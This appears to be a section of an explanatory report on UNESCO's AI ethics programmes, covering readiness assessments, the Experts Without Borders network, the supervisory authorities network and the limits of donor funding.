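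A new assessment would bring a report up to date, but it needs funding. According to UNESCO's submission, the McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries and Japan in 24, and the European Commission is supporting work in 18. If no country appears twice, these three donors account for 57 of the 70 or so assessments. A government that wants a second assessment may have to wait for a donor. It may also have to answer similar questions from another UN agency, UNDP, which had completed 26 national AI assessments of its own by July 2026 and had ten more under way.

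It is hardest to show that publishing a report changes policy. Chile acted after its assessment, but it may have done the same without one. Researchers could compare assessed countries with similar ones that had no assessment, but governments choose to take part, so the assessed countries may already have been keener to regulate AI. Repeat assessments would at least show whether a country had closed the gaps identified in its first report.

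Countries can also adopt policies and do little to implement them. According to EU-Africa Chamber, the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI, found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a government had an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. The index does not test UNESCO's assessments, but a roadmap that mainly produces another strategy document could also go unimplemented. UNESCO's questionnaire includes questions about whether a strategy has a budget, a detailed plan and a responsible body, and an official looking for a policy to copy should probably check those answers first.

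## What do the Experts Without Borders do for a government?

A readiness assessment gives a government a list of laws to write, offices to set up and staff to train. UNESCO created the experts' network to help with that work. Squicciarini named the network in her 2022 slides but didn't explain how it would operate, so public information about it comes mainly from UNESCO, other UN bodies and universities whose staff have joined.

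### From the first plan to the launch

Before either of its assessment tools existed, UNESCO wrote in a brochure that it planned to send experts to Member States "on a needs basis", particularly to developing countries. The network was one of six initiatives in the plan, which also included the Observatory, a global forum, and a group of prominent women working on AI ethics.

In June 2023, UNESCO signed an agreement with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission promised €4 million to help poorer countries develop AI laws and strategies, according to a UNESCO announcement carried by GCED Clearinghouse (2023). UNESCO undertook to set up the network, hold a forum every year, and write a toolkit on AI for people who work in the courts. The €4 million covers more than the network, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the network's budget. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's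 Director-General, praised the Commission for "financing the mobilization of experts and the organization of training", as quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*.

UNESCO launched the network in February 2024, at the forum in Slovenia where it also presented the Observatory. More than a year later, in its 2025 submission to a UN commission, UNESCO still described a Commission-funded project as "establishing" the network, so the setup may have continued well after the launch.

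### How help reaches a government

A government has to ask for help, because UNESCO offers the experts' support "on-demand". The ITU catalogue of UN work on AI lists Irakli Khodeli of UNESCO's Ethics of AI team as the contact. UNESCO manages the list of experts and sends them out for "targeted capacity-building interventions", according to *2021 UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2024), a set of slides that the Asian Development Bank posted. That suggests fairly short assignments on a particular problem. Neither the catalogue nor the 2023 announcement covers how UNESCO chooses between requests, how long an expert stays, or whether a government can turn down the person it is offered.

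According to the University of Ottawa, where one member teaches, the experts offer policy guidance, advice on legislation, and training for governments, regulators, civil society and companies. If a ministry learned from its readiness assessment that no law covers automated decisions about welfare payments, an expert could show the ministry how other countries handle such decisions, comment on a draft bill and train the officials who would apply the law. The country's parliament would still have to pass the bill and pay for enforcement.

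The experts work mainly with the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, which covers a single AI system. UNESCO's early brochure describes the ethical impact assessment as a tool to help developers find out how their data and algorithms might harm people and then make changes. UNESCO's later advertisement for a coordinator in Latin America and the Caribbean, *Expert Coordinator to implement Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same tool as a set of questions for officials who buy AI systems.

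The change suits countries that import most of their AI. A ministry in a small country has little influence over how a foreign company designs its software, but it can refuse to sign a contract. Before buying a system that ranks benefit claims, for example, an official might ask what data the developer trained it on, which claimants it is most likely to reject wrongly, and how they could appeal. An outside expert could be most useful in helping the official check the answers.

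UNESCO also recruits experts through ordinary job advertisements, so an expert who arrives on its behalf is not necessarily a member of the network. For example, it advertised for a consultant to lead the readiness assessment in Trinidad and Tobago. Another recruitment message, circulated by the Italian internet research centre Nexa as *several openings in the UNESCO AI Ethics team*, sought specialists for a project to help five countries implement the Recommendation.

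### Who the experts are

The members are independent consultants, academics, government officials and company employees. They come from more than 50 countries, according to the University of Ottawa. UNESCO looks for members with experience in designing or carrying out policies on the ethical governance of AI.

One member is Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain who holds a UNESCO chair in AI ethics. Another is Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou, who teaches communication at Ottawa and studies technology and development from a decolonial perspective. His interests include digital sovereignty, or a country's control over its own data and technology.

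The number of countries is weak evidence of regional balance, since a network could have members in 50 countries and still draw most of its members from Europe. The ITU catalogue doesn't break the membership down by region, but it names 11 academic partners. Six are in Europe or the United States, including Harvard, MIT and the London School of Economics. Africa and Latin America have one each, the University of Ghana and Colombia's Universidad del Rosario. Partner institutions are not the same as members, so their locations are only a rough indication of where the members come from.

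UNESCO evidently selects the members, because Ottawa announced that Mboa Nkoudou "has been selected". Neither the catalogue nor Ottawa's announcement gives the selection criteria, the experts' pay or the rules on conflicts of interest. UNESCO may have these, but a government should ask to see them. A company employee who advises a ministry on its purchasing rules could set the terms on which their employer later sells to it. An official on loan from another government might favour their own country's laws.

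### What the network has achieved

There appears to be no public account of an assignment from a government's request to its result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the network's advice has changed a law or improved a regulator's work. The network was 16 months old in June 2025, when, according to IE University, members met in Bangkok to discuss the next steps in supporting Member States.

The closest documented case is a training course in Egypt, although AI Spectrum India's report on the course doesn't mention the experts' network. Between March and May 2026, UNESCO's Egyptian office and the communications ministry ran three sessions for more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries. The European Commission paid for the course, which accompanied the launch of Egypt's readiness assessment. Participants learned how AI works, how to use it safely in their jobs, and how to watch for problems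 with confidentiality, data protection and bias. They reported feeling more confident afterwards.

Self-reported confidence is weak evidence that officials now make better decisions. The course also reached only about four people per ministry, and much of it was about using AI rather than regulating it. Still, an official who knows not to paste confidential records into a chatbot can prevent some harm without any new law.

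Egypt is neither one of the UN's least developed countries nor a low-income country by the World Bank's classification, so the Commission's support for UNESCO's work is not limited to the countries the 2023 announcement emphasised.

### Help for supervisory authorities

Advice on a law is of limited use if nobody enforces the law. In June 2025, at its third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok, UNESCO launched the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, whose members are institutions rather than individual experts. It also launched a network for civil society and academia. The forum drew more than 1,200 people from 88 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*.

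Luxembourg's data protection authority sent the head of its AI department to a closed session on 24 June. Attendees heard about the aims of the supervisors' network and the benefits of joining, and existing members discussed their priorities, according to CNPD (2025).

A country can take part without a dedicated AI regulator. The network also accepts bodies responsible for data protection, cybersecurity or digital governance, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026). But African membership has been low. In March 2026 UNESCO held an information session in Gabon, where its programme officer Stéphane Nze-Nguema said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join. Gabon had already set up a technical committee on AI after its 2024 readiness assessment, and was still writing a national strategy.

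Saudi Arabia has joined the network, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*. It was far better prepared, with a national data and AI authority and a personal data protection law from 2021.

UNESCO has also worked on training for supervisors with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, using EU money. The ITU catalogue dates the project to 2024 and 2025 and divides it into three phases:

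- a report on how authorities supervise AI in the EU and elsewhere
- case studies and training, including on how supervisors could use the ethical impact assessment
- a consultation leading to recommendations on what supervisors need in order to operate

The project is meant to prepare authorities to enforce the EU's binding AI Act "and related governance frameworks". UNESCO published a collection of papers from the project, *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), after a meeting in Paris that May. Only one of the eight papers comes from a regulator in the Global South, Brazil's data protection authority.

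Some of the advice could still work elsewhere. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that supervisors must keep monitoring an AI system after approving it, because its behaviour depends on new data and on how people use it. He proposes that they build up their monitoring in stages. A new supervisor would start by putting someone in charge of oversight and keeping an organised record of cases. Better-equipped supervisors would add a specialist monitoring unit, and the most advanced would follow AI systems in real time. A small data protection office could manage the first stage.

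Legal powers are harder to transfer. An authority in the EU can rely on the AI Act when it demands documents from a company or orders a product off the market. Officials in a country with no such law can attend the same training and learn what to ask for, but a company may be free to refuse. Several of the papers deal with regulatory sandboxes, which also need a regulator to run them. The project is therefore most useful to EU authorities and somewhat useful to countries with another kind of working regulator. A country with neither a law nor a regulator would benefit more from an expert who can help it draft the law.

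### Foreign models, short visits and donors' money

Visiting experts may recommend the laws they know best, whether or not those laws suit the country. The EU AI Act is a likely example, because it is detailed and the European Commission pays for much of this work.

UNESCO replies that it adapts its advice to each country. In its 2025 submission, it described the first readiness assessments funded by the McGovern Foundation as "bottom-up" and in line with local priorities. Because this is UNESCO's description of its own work, it is better evidence of what UNESCO intends than of what governments experienced. The emphasis on local expertise at Squicciarini's Rotterdam roundtable is consistent with that intention.

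Borrowing from a foreign law can also be sensible. Companies that already comply with that law can often reuse their paperwork, so a small market has a better chance of getting their cooperation than it would with unique rules. Copying the whole law is risky, though, because it may include provisions that no existing or affordable office could enforce. A local lawyer working with the visiting expert could remove those from the draft.

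Experts also leave, and may take their skills with them. Partly for this reason, UNESCO offers training, and its Japanese-funded projects bring together officials from different countries to learn from one another. Officials who complete an ethical impact assessment with an expert's help may be able to do the next one themselves, whereas an expert who completes it alone leaves the ministry with just one report. UNESCO could check this cheaply by asking ministries a year after the visit how many assessments they had carried out on their own, though some of the trained staff would probably have changed jobs by then.

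The concern that the network depends on donors is harder to answer. The ITU catalogue lists the network as open-ended, but donors pay for projects that end. In its submission, UNESCO names only the Commission as a funder of the network. That funding is part of a project that also tests both assessment tools in 18 countries. If this is the project agreed in 2023, its €4 million comes to about €220,000 per country, before UNESCO pays for the network, the forums and the courts toolkit. That could cover a study and some training, but not the running costs of a new authority.

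Some donors have funded readiness assessments more than once. The McGovern Foundation has funded three rounds and Japan two. Without donors, the poorest countries would probably get very little help of this kind.

The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. This should not directly affect the network's funding, since the US government is not among the donors UNESCO names for its AI ethics projects. The McGovern Foundation is American, but private. The indirect effect could be larger, because Member States' dues help pay for UNESCO's permanent staff, and the network needs staff to handle requests and find suitable experts.

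UNESCO held its fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026, with about 1,200 participants, according to Xinhua's Arabic service. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority, told delegates that countries should share principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures, Xinhua's English service reported.

Ministers met there behind closed doors and adopted a joint declaration. It calls on UNESCO to give states more help with national strategies and asks for particular attention to developing countries, "notably in Africa", according to a Senegalese press agency report, allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). The declaration also calls for narrowing gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure. The report does not mention the experts' network or any new money for it.
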